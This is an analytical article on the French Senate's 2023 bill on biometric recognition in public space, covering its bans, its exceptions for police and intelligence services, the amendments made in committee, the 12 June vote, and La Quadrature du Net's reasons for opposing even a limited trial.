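# La Quadrature du Net and the 2023 French Senate bill on biometric recognition in public space

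## What the bill would have banned and allowed

On 12 June 2023 the French Senate adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public space, meaning the use of software to recognise people by their faces or other bodily traits. The bill would have generally banned identifying people this way remotely and without their consent, with exceptions for police and intelligence services during a three-year trial. La Quadrature du Net (LQDN), a French digital rights association, opposed both the exceptions and holding any trial. The bill then went to the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, but never became law.

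La Quadrature du Net, which has existed since 2008, launched the Technopolice campaign with local collectives in 2019 to document and oppose new police surveillance technology. It had gone to court over police facial recognition before the bill appeared. It also filed a complaint with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 15,248 people against the police file used for that recognition.

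### How a match comes about

Facial recognition software turns a face in a camera image or photograph into a numerical model, called a biometric template, and compares it with one or more others. Philippe Bas, the Senate law committee's rapporteur on the bill, points out in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique* (2023) that the result is only ever a probability. The software can measure how closely two templates match but cannot establish that they belong to the same person.

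The bill relies on three distinctions, one of which is between authentication and identification. Authentication compares one biometric template with one other to check that a person is who they say they are. The automatic Parafe gates at French airports do this by matching a traveller's face with their passport. Identification compares one template with many, to find out who someone is or to find a wanted person in a crowd. It is more intrusive because the software also has to process the faces of people nobody is looking for.

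The bill also distinguished between real-time and after-the-fact use. In real-time use, the software matches faces as people pass a camera, so that police can act at once. After-the-fact use means searching existing images, usually recordings.

The remaining distinction, drawn by French law, is between policing that aims to prevent harm and policing that investigates offences. Different authorities supervise the two. Under the bill, the intelligence services would have handled preventive use of identification, supervised by the Prime Minister and the CNCTR, the independent commission that gives opinions on intelligence techniques and checks their use. Criminal investigators would have answered to a prosecutor or a judge.

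### What French law already allowed in 2023

Biometric data count as sensitive under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing them except in a few cases, such as explicit consent or an important public interest. A separate directive lets police process them only when absolutely necessary, and with safeguards. No French statute dealt specifically with biometric recognition. The committee's summary, the Sénat's *Reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (2023), lists two permanent uses in places open to the public: the Parafe gates and searches of the TAJ. The city of Nice and the operator of the Paris airports had run trials, but none became permanent.

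The TAJ (*traitement des antécédents judiciaires*) is the French police file of criminal records, which the government created by decree in May 2012. It holds photographs of suspects, whether or not they were convicted, and of missing persons and unidentified bodies. Investigators can compare a picture of an unknown offender with these photographs to see whether the person is already on file. According to Bas, the national police did so 498,871 times in 2021 and the gendarmerie, the military force that polices mainly rural areas, about 117,000 times. In absolute terms, such searches were already routine, but Bas calls their share marginal, at around 3.2 per cent of some 15.3 million consultations of the file. That percentage covers only the police searches; including the gendarmerie's raises it to 4 per cent.

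LQDN challenged these searches before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and lost in April 2022. The court accepted that officers could not make such comparisons by hand and that the searches could be absolutely necessary for finding offenders. It also took into account that the rules on the TAJ did not authorise large-scale matching of street images against it. Bas concludes that police could not run video surveillance recordings against the whole TAJ, and that even searching a recording for one known person was legally doubtful. The bill's provisions on after-the-fact use addressed this gap.

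Parliament had also just set up a trial of a related technology in the Olympics law of 19 May 2023. This was algorithmic video surveillance, software that analyses camera images to detect events such as a crowd movement or an abandoned bag. The version before deputies in March, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), ruled out biometric data and facial recognition altogether.

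### The ban and the common rules

Article 1 of the adopted text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (2023), would have banned the processing of biometric data to identify a person remotely in public space or in any place open to the public, unless that person had given explicit, free and informed consent. The ban would have applied to private operators as well as the state. Data protection law lets the government authorise such systems by decree, but the bill would have removed that power, even in cases of absolute necessity. Exceptions would have required reasons of exceptional gravity, prior authorisation and a check by an independent authority, and would have had to follow the trial conditions set out in the bill. Article 1 would also have banned sorting or scoring people on the basis of their biometric data, without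 exception, even with their consent.

Article 1 bis limited the exceptions to three years from the law's promulgation. Six months before that period ended, the government would have had to report to parliament on whether to drop, change or keep the exceptions.

Article 1 ter set the rules for all the software. A program could only give the probability that a person in the images was the person sought, and it could show that score only after the comparison and only for matches. No decision about an individual and no prosecution could rest on the score alone. Qualified officers, each personally authorised, had to examine every alert. The software could not link automatically to other files of personal data. According to Bas, this meant that investigators could not have compared everyone on a recording with the photographs in the TAJ to see who matched.

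Under the bill, the state could develop the software itself, commission it or buy it. Each program would then have needed an impact assessment setting out its expected benefits and risks, and a government decree reviewed by the Conseil d'État. Before the decree, the CNIL, or the CNCTR for intelligence software, had to give an opinion. Developers could train programs on sample images from dedicated cameras for up to four months after recording.

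### Who could have used it, and on whose authority

Within these common rules the conditions varied a good deal from one use to the next.

| Use | Who authorises it | For how long | Offences or threats | Erasure of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control at major events, by authentication (article 2) | No case-by-case authorisation; a decree designates the event and its sites, and the state's system must follow the CNIL's standard rules | No limit in the article | Particular risk of terrorism or of serious harm to people | No period in the article |
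| After-the-fact use by criminal investigators (article 3) | Prosecutor or investigating judge, in writing | No limit in the article | Terrorism; offences involving weapons of mass destruction, arms or explosives; offences against the person that carry five years in prison or more; unexplained deaths and disappearances; fugitives | Offences: end of the investigation, three years at most. Deaths and disappearances: once the missing person is found, 20 years at most. Fugitives: no period |
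| After-the-fact use by intelligence services (article 4) | Prime Minister, after an opinion from the CNCTR | One month, renewable | Terrorism | No period in the article; the CNCTR can recommend destruction |
| Real-time use by domestic intelligence (article 5) | Prime Minister, after an opinion from the CNCTR | 48 hours, renewable if no other means would work | Terrorist risk at a major sports, recreational or cultural event | No period in the article; the CNCTR can recommend destruction |
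| Real-time use by criminal investigators (article 6) | Prosecutor or investigating judge; a different judge for renewals | 24 hours from a prosecutor, 48 from an investigating judge, renewable | Terrorism; attacks on the fundamental interests of the nation; the gravest organised crime; disappearance or abduction of minors | Offences: end of the investigation, three years at most. Missing minors: once found, 20 years at most |

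The access control in article 2 applied to people working at an event, such as staff, contractors and volunteers. It did not apply to spectators or participants, and it applied to local residents only if they agreed. The people it covered had no alternative to the biometric check, though the organiser had to inform them beforehand. The state also had to show why the restricted areas needed such reliable identity checks.

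Under article 3, investigators could search only images that were already part of their case. Article 4 limited the intelligence services to video surveillance images they held. They could search for a previously identified person who might be linked to a threat. They could also search for people in that person's circle who might have information, with a separate authorisation for each. For images gathered by other means, such as a hidden camera, article 4 only required the services to state that they would use biometric software when they applied to use that technique. This clause did not itself limit such use to terrorism.

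The authority could approve either form of real-time use only if less intrusive means were unavailable or would seriously endanger officers. The people sought had to be on a closed list drawn up in advance, and the cameras had to be separate from the ordinary video surveillance network. Articles 3 and 4 contain no such last-resort test, so only the general principles of necessity and proportionality in article 1 would have applied. The omission is a little surprising in article 3, because the bill's sponsors had presented that use as subsidiary to other methods in *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (Daubresse, de Belenet and colleagues, 2023).

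For intelligence use, articles 4 and 5 left the rules on erasure to general intelligence law or to later decrees, so the bill itself did not specify how long a service could keep the result of a search.

### The exception with no end date

A further provision, article 4 A, allowed biometric processing of the contents of the TAJ to help identify people after the fact in the search for perpetrators of criminal offences. It set no minimum level of seriousness for the offence and did not require each search to be authorised. The committee added it because the new ban on after-the-fact identification might otherwise have covered searches that police were already making hundreds of thousands of times a year.

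Under article 1 bis, articles 1 ter, 5 and 6 expire after three years, as do the passages that articles 2, 3 and 4 insert into existing codes and laws. Article 4 A is not included, although the title of its chapter refers to a trial. The bill would therefore have given facial recognition in the TAJ, previously based on a decree, a statutory basis with no end date. This fits the committee's stated purpose of letting police carry on as before, but not Bas's claim in the same report that every use of biometric recognition in public space would be allowed only as a trial.

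Article 4 A would have permanently allowed searches using software that meets the conditions of article 1 ter, but those conditions would have expired after three years. The text leaves unclear what would have happened then. The permission could have become unusable, in which case the permanent ban in article 1 might have covered the same searches that article 4 A was meant to protect. Alternatively, the searches could have continued without the bill's rules on probability scores, human review and links between files. Parliament would probably have had to return to the question before the three years were up.

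### What the Senate changed

The version of 5 April 2023, by senators Marc-Philippe Daubresse and Arnaud de Belenet with many co-signatories, drew on a Senate report of the previous year. Its ban covered only real-time recognition. On 31 May the law committee extended the ban to after-the-fact use, which it judged equally intrusive because it allows the authorities to track people long after an event. But the committee also exempted authentication and identification with consent.

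The committee also cut back most of the exceptions. The bill that Daubresse and colleagues introduced would have allowed after-the-fact searches in investigations of any offence that carries three years in prison, and intelligence searches for purposes ranging from national defence to preventing collective violence. It would also have let event organisers, including private companies, run access control and apply it to residents. In article 6, on real-time criminal investigations, the committee removed arms offences, ordinary violent crime and the search for fugitives, but added organised crime and attacks on the fundamental interests of the nation.

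The largest change was to article 5. In the April version, police officers would have applied to the prefect, the government's representative in each *département*, to use real-time recognition at an event. The committee restricted this use to the domestic intelligence service and to terrorism, and moved the decision to the Prime Minister. According to Bas, it did so partly because prefects would have lacked the information to judge a request, and intelligence services might have been reluctant to give them a list of targets. Another reason was that appeals against a prefect's decision would have gone to ordinary administrative courts, where both sides must see all the evidence. Under the intelligence regime, a special panel of the Conseil d'État with clearance for defence secrets hears such cases.

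The transfer moved the decision to a higher authority and made it less visible. The April version required the authorities to inform the public, unless circumstances or the aim of the operation ruled this out, and to report to the CNIL every three months. Both duties disappeared, as did a rule that kept the cameras away from the surroundings of places of worship and the routes of declared demonstrations. Bas writes that the committee left the geographical scope of article 5 unchanged. This is true of the main formula, which covers the venue, its surroundings and the transport that serves it directly, but the two exclusions were removed along with the prefect's procedure.

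The committee also dropped a planned scientific and ethics committee that was to evaluate the trial in public reports. It objected that setting the new body's membership by decree did not guarantee independence, and that evaluation was parliament's job. It substituted an assessment in the CNCTR's public annual report, within the limits of defence secrecy.

The full Senate adopted the committee's version with amendments, according to the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral, Séance du lundi 12 juin 2023* (2023). It made two substantive additions to the committee's text, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (2023). The first required the state, when it commissioned software from an outside developer, to check that developer's interests and activities over the past five years for conflicts. The second was a sentence in article 1 bis stating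 that the trial in no way prejudged whether the systems would become permanent. This sentence imposed no obligation, since the three-year limit was already in the text.

### An example: a suspect at the stadium

If the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, expected a named terrorism suspect at a football final, it could apply under article 5 for authorisation to use real-time recognition. It would have to show that the match was particularly exposed to terrorism, that the suspect posed a grave and immediate threat to public order, and that less intrusive means would not suffice. The CNCTR would give its opinion and the Prime Minister would decide. If the Prime Minister went against the opinion, the Conseil d'État would rule in closed session. The number of simultaneous authorisations would also have to stay within a limit set by the Prime Minister.

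The DGSI could then install dedicated cameras at the gates, around the stadium and on the transport lines leading to it. The software would make a template of every passing face and compare it with the suspect's. It would check tens of thousands of spectators to find one man, though officers would see only the matches, each with its probability. An authorised officer would examine each alert before anyone acted on it. The service would log the alert and what followed, and the CNCTR could inspect the log and the images at any time. The authorisation would lapse after 48 hours unless the service could show that recognition was still the only way to find the suspect.

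Article 6 would apply if the same man were the subject of a criminal investigation and the aim were to gather evidence or identify offenders. A prosecutor could authorise the search for 24 hours, or an investigating judge for 48, in a reasoned decision naming the people and places concerned. Neither the Prime Minister nor the CNCTR would be involved. Any extension would need the approval of the *juge des libertés et de la détention*, a judge who rules on detention and intrusive measures and does not run the investigation. The authorisation would go on the case file and could not be appealed, and the recordings would be sealed. Investigators would have to erase the personal data when the case closed, and after three years at the latest. Article 6 is not limited to events, so the cameras could be in any street or station named in the decision.

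## The sponsors' case for a limited trial, and the doubts raised in the Senate

The bill grew out of an inquiry that the Senate's law committee began in October 2020. The inquiry's three rapporteurs were Marc-Philippe Daubresse of the conservative Les Républicains, the centrist Arnaud de Belenet and the Socialist Jérôme Durain. On 10 May 2022 the committee unanimously adopted their report, *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public* (Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain, 2022), which contained 30 proposals for averting a surveillance society. The report described a public split between supporters of a moratorium on all biometric technology and people who stressed its benefits.

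The three senators wanted a limited trial rather than a moratorium or unrestricted police use. They proposed to ban four practices for both public and private operators: social scoring; sorting people by ethnic origin, sex or sexual orientation; analysing emotions; and remote real-time biometric surveillance in public space. The security forces would have had narrow exceptions to the last ban, but not at demonstrations or near places of worship. A three-year law would then have allowed trials of individual uses, with scientists and ethics specialists publishing independent evaluations.

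Daubresse first tried to bring facial recognition into the 2023 Olympics law. He withdrew his amendment before the Senate discussed it, because senators agreed that the subject needed its own debate. Bas adds that the technology was unlikely to be fully operational in time for the Games. Daubresse and de Belenet introduced their separate bill that April.

### The case for a ban with exceptions

Biometric recognition came under general data protection law, which Bas considered poorly suited to it. He thought gaps in the law let new uses spread, particularly among private operators, before society had decided whether it wanted them. De Belenet likewise argued that public authorities had to master the technology rather than leave it to companies.

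There was little evidence that companies were using biometric recognition without legal limits. The few permanent uses in places open to the public were mainly by the state, and existing law did apply to companies. At a committee hearing, Karin Kiefer, the CNIL's director of sanctions, mentioned a penalty against the firm Clearview in a facial recognition case. The legal gap was more serious for the government, which could authorise biometric systems by decree, as it had done for searches of the TAJ.

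The sponsors' case was strongest on the bill's ban, to which only parliament could have created exceptions. Daubresse compared this approach with bioethics, where the law sets prohibitions that apply to everyone. De Belenet saw the ban as a choice about the kind of society France wanted to be.

Thomas Dossus, an Ecologist senator, replied that the bill could have stopped at the ban and added penalties for illegal use. Bas had told the committee that an absolute ban would be futile because people already used facial recognition on their phones and borders were open, and that France would lose chances to prevent attacks or find criminals. He also rejected complete freedom to use the technology, which he thought would lead to social control and abuse of power.

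His comparison with phones is weak, because unlocking a phone is authentication with the owner's consent, which a ban on remote identification would not affect. The lost chances are a stronger argument, since even Durain, who opposed the bill, accepted that recognition would help in abduction cases, in the search for specific dangerous people and when the authorities had identified a terrorist threat.

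It remained unclear how often facial recognition would help. According to the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2023), Daubresse recalled that, as mayor, he had to tell a family that their 27-year-old son had died in the Bataclan, the Paris concert hall that terrorists attacked in 2015. He had vowed to do everything he could to prevent another such attack, but he did not claim that facial recognition would have stopped that one. Durain argued that no camera could have prevented the most recent tragedies, which people on the spot had ended. Some intelligence services had told him that facial recognition was not what they needed, and one expert had told him that it would cost even more than the billions already spent on video surveillance.

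### The case for a trial, and for acting at once

Since France had not tried most of these uses, Bas thought only a trial could show whether they were worth having. Permission would lapse after three years unless parliament voted again, which Bas called a self-destruct clause. Daubresse's model was the 2017 law on internal security and terrorism, which had also begun with temporary powers and a duty to report to parliament. He said everyone now recognised that the law was useful.

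Bas wanted the trial partly because the technology could still make mistakes. Daubresse was more confident and put the reliability of the leading French algorithms at over 99 per cent, without saying what the figure measured. If a system wrongly flagged one face in a hundred, a crowd of 50,000 would produce 500 false alerts. A trial could at least have established the real rate of false alerts.

The trial would also have needed a credible evaluator. The law committee had already removed the independent scientific and ethics committee from the bill, but some senators seem to have had the earlier version in mind. Daubresse still described the ethics committee in his speech on 12 June. Jean-Claude Requier, speaking for a centre-left group that mostly voted in favour, said that such a committee would have to accompany any trial.

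The sponsors also wanted to act quickly because the European Union was preparing its own rules. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed a regulation on artificial intelligence that would ban real-time identification by police in public spaces, except to find victims, counter threats such as terrorist attacks and trace suspects in certain serious offences. Bas did not expect the regulation to take effect before 2025. He wanted France to set its own principles first, as it had in bioethics, and thought this would strengthen its position in the negotiations. Daubresse feared that France would otherwise have to accept supranational rules without having had a say in them.

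Dominique Faure, the junior minister representing the government, drew the opposite conclusion from the same timetable. She argued that a French law might differ from the position France was defending in Brussels, and that parliament would soon have to revise it. The trial would also have run well past 2025. She expected authorities faced with a temporary French law and a lasting European one to follow the European rules.

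Daubresse's remaining argument was industrial. Thales and Idemia, two of the world's leading companies in the field, are French, and he told the committee that technology was leaving the country for lack of clear legislation. Daubresse and colleagues had specified in 2022 that researchers had to obtain the consent of everyone in a training dataset for each new project, which made such datasets almost impossible for public laboratories to build. The bill allowed some training on images from dedicated cameras but created no general framework for research. Faure doubted that companies would invest in complying with rules that might change within a year or two, so the expiry date meant to protect civil liberties weakened the industrial case.

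### What the CNIL's secretary general would accept

On 23 May 2023, eight days before rewriting the bill, the committee heard Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe, the CNIL's secretary general. The CNIL's governing college had not taken a position on the bill, so he spoke for the staff and drew on the college's earlier opinions. His evidence, which Bas reproduces in his report, became the main reference for senators uneasy about the trial.

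He listed five risks. People could lose their anonymity in the street, the software could identify the wrong person, and it could make more mistakes with some groups than with others. People might also stay away from demonstrations if they thought cameras could recognise them. Hackers could steal the biometric data, which is particularly serious because people can't change their faces.

He was least worried about access control by authentication, which he thought existing law already allowed. He was also willing to see a trial of after-the-fact searches in criminal investigations, but not on the terms of the April bill, whose threshold of three years in prison would have covered every theft. He wanted investigators to try their usual methods first and to check matches thoroughly. He also wanted the law to specify whether they could look only for a known person or could identify everyone at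 a scene, for example to find witnesses.

He considered real-time use different in kind. Police have to react at once, so human checks are weakest when a mistake can have immediate consequences. Nobody yet knew whether the simpler algorithmic cameras in the Olympics law were useful. Police could already compare an image recorded during an assault with the TAJ. This was slower, but he suggested that the delay might have to be accepted to keep live recognition out of public space.

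Bas asked Dutheillet de Lamothe whether he was afraid that a trial would inevitably become permanent. He said he was not, since parliament would have to vote for that. But he said that "choosing to experiment is already creating a system", and he worried that someone could misuse a real-time system as soon as it existed, whatever the safeguards. The authorities would need a working system before they could switch on recognition for 48 hours at a magistrate's request.

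An expiry date does not answer this objection, because the risk begins on the first day of the trial. The bill did reduce the risk in one respect by requiring separate, dedicated cameras, whereas the secretary general had described a network in which existing surveillance centres would gain access to biometric databases. He agreed that cameras put up for a few hours and then removed would be less risky, but said that the authorities did not generally work that way.

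### The intelligence regime as an answer

At the same hearing, Bas asked whether it would help to put real-time use at major events under the rules for intelligence techniques, which leave the decision to the Prime Minister. Dutheillet de Lamothe replied that if parliament went ahead, this was the least it should do. The committee adopted the idea on 31 May. Bas compared facial recognition with a tracker under a car or a microphone in a flat, which those rules already covered, and argued that the system had proved effective since 2015.

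The change strengthened oversight but did not address whether the system should exist, and the secretary general had still advised against the system. The committee followed his advice on after-the-fact searches only in part. It narrowed the list of offences but left out his condition that searches be a last resort, and it let the intelligence services keep searching for people in a suspect's circle, a category he had found too broad.

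Durain doubted that the intelligence regime was as solid as Bas believed. He told the committee that an official in the Prime Minister's office had recently approved 300 surveillance measures by mistake. Dossus was concerned about what counts as terrorism. He said the interior ministry was seeking to tap the phones of environmental activists, whom it apparently regarded as terrorists. But he also said the Prime Minister's office was blocking these requests, which is some evidence that requiring approval at a higher level could restrain the ministry.

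### Why Durain and the government held back

Durain's refusal to sign the bill was awkward for its sponsors, who presented it as faithful to the report he had written with them. Daubresse said they had involved him in drafting the bill. Durain did not consider facial recognition dangerous in itself, and told the Senate that this was not a bad bill. He objected mainly to the timing and the procedure.

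Only weeks earlier, during the debates on the Olympics law, ministers and senators, including Durain, had promised there would be no facial recognition at the Games. Because the bill came from members of parliament, it also lacked the impact assessment that accompanies a government bill. Durain wanted a national debate, perhaps a citizens' convention, and preferred to act together with the rest of Europe. He also feared a ratchet effect. French politicians all rejected the Chinese model of surveillance in 2023, but he was not sure they still would in ten years, or under a different majority.

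De Belenet replied that there was no good or bad moment for such a choice, and that the bill was the start of the public debate many had demanded. The debate on 12 June lasted two hours, including the vote.

The government had other reasons for its reluctance. Faure said that the interior ministry was working day and night on the algorithmic cameras for the Games and could not take on facial recognition as well. Local authorities and private operators owned 98 per cent of the cameras in France, and nobody had settled who would draw up the list of dangerous people. When she said that the state was best placed to work out such operational questions, Daubresse called out that this was parliament's job. She would have preferred a later government bill but left the decision to the Senate's "wisdom", the formula a French government uses to stay neutral.

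Her criticisms of individual articles were often the opposite of the CNIL's. She thought the real-time system in article 5 met no clearly defined need. In her view, dedicated cameras would take too long to install in an emergency and would cover too little ground, so she favoured using ordinary video surveillance. She also favoured opening the system to police forces beyond the intelligence services. She saw a real need for live recognition in criminal investigations, but regretted that the committee had excluded the search for fugitives.

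She also objected to requiring a statute for every biometric system. The 2022 report had itself proposed that the government use decrees to let investigators and intelligence services run biometric searches of certain police files. Her criticisms showed that the limits that made the trial acceptable to cautious senators also made it less useful to the ministry that would have had to run it.

### The debate and the vote of 12 June

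The Ecologist and Communist groups tabled amendments to delete the articles containing the exceptions, but the Senate rejected them all. Bas complained that, after the committee had spent so much time on common safeguards, its opponents wanted to remove the uses those safeguards covered.

The Ecologists also proposed explicitly banning software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Faure replied that emotion recognition did not use such data, because data were biometric only if they uniquely identified a person. The amendment was rejected, so the bill still lacked one of the four bans in the 2022 report, although Daubresse had listed that ban again in his speech that afternoon.

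Another amendment would have stopped developers from training software on images of passers-by. Dossus said that people in the street would otherwise become guinea pigs without their consent. Bas answered that without this training the software would keep making the errors everyone wanted to avoid.

The Senate did adopt Dossus's sentence stating that the trial in no way prejudged whether the systems would become permanent. Bas thought it did neither good nor harm and supported it to reassure those who had proposed it, while Faure considered it superfluous. The Socialist Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie took it more seriously because, in her experience, parliament kept approving trials and then making them permanent without anyone evaluating them, even when the law required an evaluation. The Senate also adopted the check on software developers' conflicts of interest proposed by André Reichardt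 and colleagues, who wanted to restore some of the transparency the committee had removed.

The bill then passed by 226 votes to 117. The official record of the Sénat gives the following breakdown by group:

| Group | For | Against | Did not take part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Les Républicains (conservative) | 143 | 0 | 2 |
| Union Centriste (centrist) | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Les Indépendants (centre-right) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
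| RDSE (mostly centre-left) | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Socialist group | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| RDPI (supporters of President Macron) | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Communist group | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Ecologist group | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| No group | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two Républicains who did not take part were the president of the Senate and the senator chairing the sitting. Another Républicain, Alain Houpert, said the next day that he had meant to vote against.

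The unanimity of 2022 had gone, and the split was not simply between left and right. All 24 senators in the group closest to the government voted against the bill, although the government was officially neutral. Their speaker, Nicole Duranton, supported the bans but rejected the exceptions, relying on the CNIL's evidence. She wanted to see the results of the Olympics trial before parliament considered going any further.

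## Why La Quadrature du Net rejects even a limited trial

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) does not seem to have published anything specifically on the Senate bill. The written contributions listed in Bas's report include ones from Amnesty International France and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights association, but none from LQDN. Bas heard in person from two deputies and from officials of the ministries, the domestic intelligence service and the CNCTR, but not from any associations. LQDN may have been busy with the Olympics law. It was still fighting that law when the senators introduced their bill on 5 April 2023, and two weeks later it asked the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, to strike down the law's article on algorithmic video surveillance.

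The Senate's 2022 inquiry had already heard LQDN's views from two of its members, Benoît Piédallu and Bastien Le Querrec, and had also heard representatives of Amnesty and the LDH. LQDN has since opposed a comparable trial in a letter to deputies, *Note sur l'article 9 de la proposition de loi* (2024). That trial would let investigators run analysis software on recorded images, which LQDN saw as a way to legalise sorting people by bodily traits.

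La Quadrature du Net's case against the 2023 bill has to be inferred from its texts on other subjects, but these leave little doubt that it opposes the bill. *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) demands an outright ban on facial recognition, opposes its technical and commercial development, and says that the association does not want a better legal framework. The text comes from a March 2026 brochure, and LQDN republished it that November after the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that facial recognition would be used to identify people taking part in a protest movement.

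Félix Tréguer, a researcher and member of LQDN, gives the most developed version of the argument in his 2025 essay *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*. He accepts that the algorithms of suppliers such as Idemia have become much more reliable, but by his reasoning a system that never made a mistake would be worse, because nobody could escape it. Much of what the Senate committee added to the bill, such as the probability scores and the officer who checks every alert, protects people against false matches but does not address this objection.

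### Faces as keys to police files

Tréguer mainly argues that facial recognition turns faces into index terms, so an officer who has a picture of someone can look up their name, place of birth and address. If police could do this in real time, he writes, going out with an uncovered face would be like carrying an unforgeable identity card that the government could read at any moment. La Quadrature du Net compares the face to a barcode and adds that people cannot escape identification because they are required to keep their faces uncovered.

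This describes article 4 A of the bill better than the articles on real-time use. According to Tréguer, the TAJ contains nearly 10 million photographs of faces. Article 4 A would have confirmed, with no end date, that investigators could search it for a stranger's name using a picture. Articles 5 and 6 relied on closed lists, so officers would not have learned the name of a spectator who matched nobody on them, though the software would still have measured that spectator's face. LQDN could correctly reply that a longer list would turn the same equipment into the system Tréguer fears, but that argument concerns a later law.

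LQDN had already challenged the indexing of faces in the TAJ in court, but the Conseil d'État rejected its case on 26 April 2022 (no. 442364). Two weeks later, the Sénat's inquiry reported that it could not obtain any assessment of whether the results were useful to investigators, who had been able to run such searches since 2012. Its rapporteurs suggested adding a page to the software where investigators could rate the matches. The court had accepted the need for a tool whose usefulness the senators could not find documented, which gives LQDN some reason to doubt that a legal test of necessity, which the bill relied on throughout, would restrain the police much.

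### Identity checks that nobody notices

In September 2019, gendarmerie headquarters invited Tréguer and a colleague to discuss the "social acceptability" of facial recognition with police officials, prefects, scientists and industrialists. A colonel presented a memo he had just published. He considered it an advantage that the technology would make checks invisible, and thought unbiased algorithms could end years of controversy over racial profiling, "since identity checks would be permanent and universal".

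The colonel had a point about fairness, because a camera that checks everyone does not single anyone out. For Tréguer, checking everyone is the problem. A person whom officers stop in the street at least knows they are being checked and can object.

La Quadrature du Net places these checks in a long history of identification in France. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon, who worked for the Paris police, proposed a system of body measurements for recognising people already on file. The authorities later used photographs and measurements to keep track of anarchists and colonial subjects, and from 1912 they required people with no fixed address to carry a booklet containing their measurements. Foreigners then had to carry residence cards, and the Vichy government extended identity cards to all citizens. The bill also began with people few would defend, terrorists and the most serious criminals. Such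 measures have spread before, but this does not prove that parliament would have been unable to stop this one from spreading.

The bill limited real-time checks to closed lists and authorisations of 24 or 48 hours, so they would have been neither permanent nor universal. They could well have been invisible, since the committee had removed the duty to inform the public. Restoring that duty would have answered this part of the objection.

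The senators of 2022 wanted more police files to be searchable by face, but not for identity checks in the street. La Brèche's *Les forces de l'ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), an interview with the journalist Ariane Lavrilleux of the investigative outlet Disclose, describes such a check in Marseille in April 2025. Police officers photographed Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook, with their work phones. He did not have to show any papers, and he says they left him alone once they saw that he was in France legally. This is one young man's account, and the check was not hidden from him, since he could see the phones pointing at him. But the police used his face in place of an identity card, and Lavrilleux says they use the facial recognition tool illegally.

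### Equipment already in place

Tréguer thinks that a law authorising real-time recognition could take effect very quickly, because France already has the cameras, facial images and algorithms, and mainly lacks the legal permission to connect them. He counts around 90,000 cameras in public streets. Besides the TAJ, the state holds facial images in most immigration files and in the TES, a database created in 2016 that covers everyone with an identity card or passport. Private companies supply the algorithms.

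The bill's rules on separate cameras and on links between files would have prevented this. The Sénat's inquiry had also refused to open the TES to facial recognition. Some witnesses had asked for it, and the rapporteurs agreed that it would make identification more effective but found it disproportionate.

These limits were real, but a later majority could have removed them by an ordinary law, and the government was already arguing for the use of existing cameras. The inquiry that proposed the limits also recommended adding facial recognition to the file of wanted persons. It listed other candidates raised in its hearings, including files on radicalisation and threats to public security. LQDN can therefore cite the inquiry's own recommendations to argue that the number of searchable files would grow.

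If the equipment exists anyway, defeating the bill would not have removed it. The general ban in article 1 would have placed a statutory limit on what the government had been able to do by decree. LQDN's position makes most sense as support for such a ban without the exceptions. Deputies had seen a proposal of this kind in an amendment to the Olympics bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, which would have prohibited all remote biometric identification, whether by face, voice, gait or behaviour. The amendment cited a 2021 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had asked for a general ban.

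### What a trial leaves behind

LQDN's objections to trials as such come mostly from its campaign against the Olympics law. Reclaim Your Face's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance* reproduces LQDN's response to the deputies' vote of March 2023. In that response, LQDN calls the law a precedent that "opens the gates" to facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. The Senate bill followed within weeks, but it is weaker evidence for this warning than the timing suggests, because it came out of the 2022 inquiry and its sponsors might well have introduced it anyway.

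In the same text, LQDN promised to fight to keep the Olympics trial temporary. So it does see some value in an expiry date, at least when it has failed to prevent a trial.

*Contribution extérieure* (Piédallu, Dujardin and colleagues, 2023) raises a more technical objection. LQDN, the LDH, a lawyers' union, a magistrates' union and a researchers' association sent this submission to the Conseil constitutionnel. Developers train an algorithm on many images, adjusting it until it gives the right results. They can then delete the images and still have the algorithm, the trial's most valuable product, after the trial ends. Software trained at a sports event could later monitor a demonstration, or its owner could sell it abroad.

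The same would have applied to the Senate bill, whose four-month limit on training covered only the images and not what the programs had learned from them. Parliament could have required developers to destroy the trained software if it did not renew the trial. This would have answered the objection, but somewhat reduced the industrial benefits that Daubresse hoped for.

Piédallu and colleagues also argue that nobody had shown why the surveillance was necessary. The preparatory work and debates on the Olympics law contained no explanation of how the software would reveal terrorist risks, or why existing security measures at events were inadequate. They cite a February 2023 judgment in which the German constitutional court held that only a serious and specific danger could justify automated police data analysis.

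LQDN argues that the state must demonstrate the need for biometric recognition before it interferes with people's rights. A trial in public space would interfere with those rights to find out whether the need exists, and for LQDN neither an expiry date nor a judge's authorisation changes that. Bas would have found this objection the hardest to answer, since he wanted the trial to find out whether recognition was worth having.

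Taken strictly, the principle would rule out almost any new police technique, since evidence that something works usually comes from using it. Still, tests with volunteers could have measured how often the software made mistakes, though not whether it led to more arrests. The senators could have learned something about arrests from results abroad, and the inquiry's rapporteurs had gone to London in April 2022 to meet the officers responsible for facial recognition in the Metropolitan Police and the South Wales Police.

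The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the argument against the Olympics law. As the CNIL's secretary general told Bas and his colleagues, the Conseil found the article balanced but noted that it excluded facial recognition. It is unclear how the Conseil would have judged the Senate bill.

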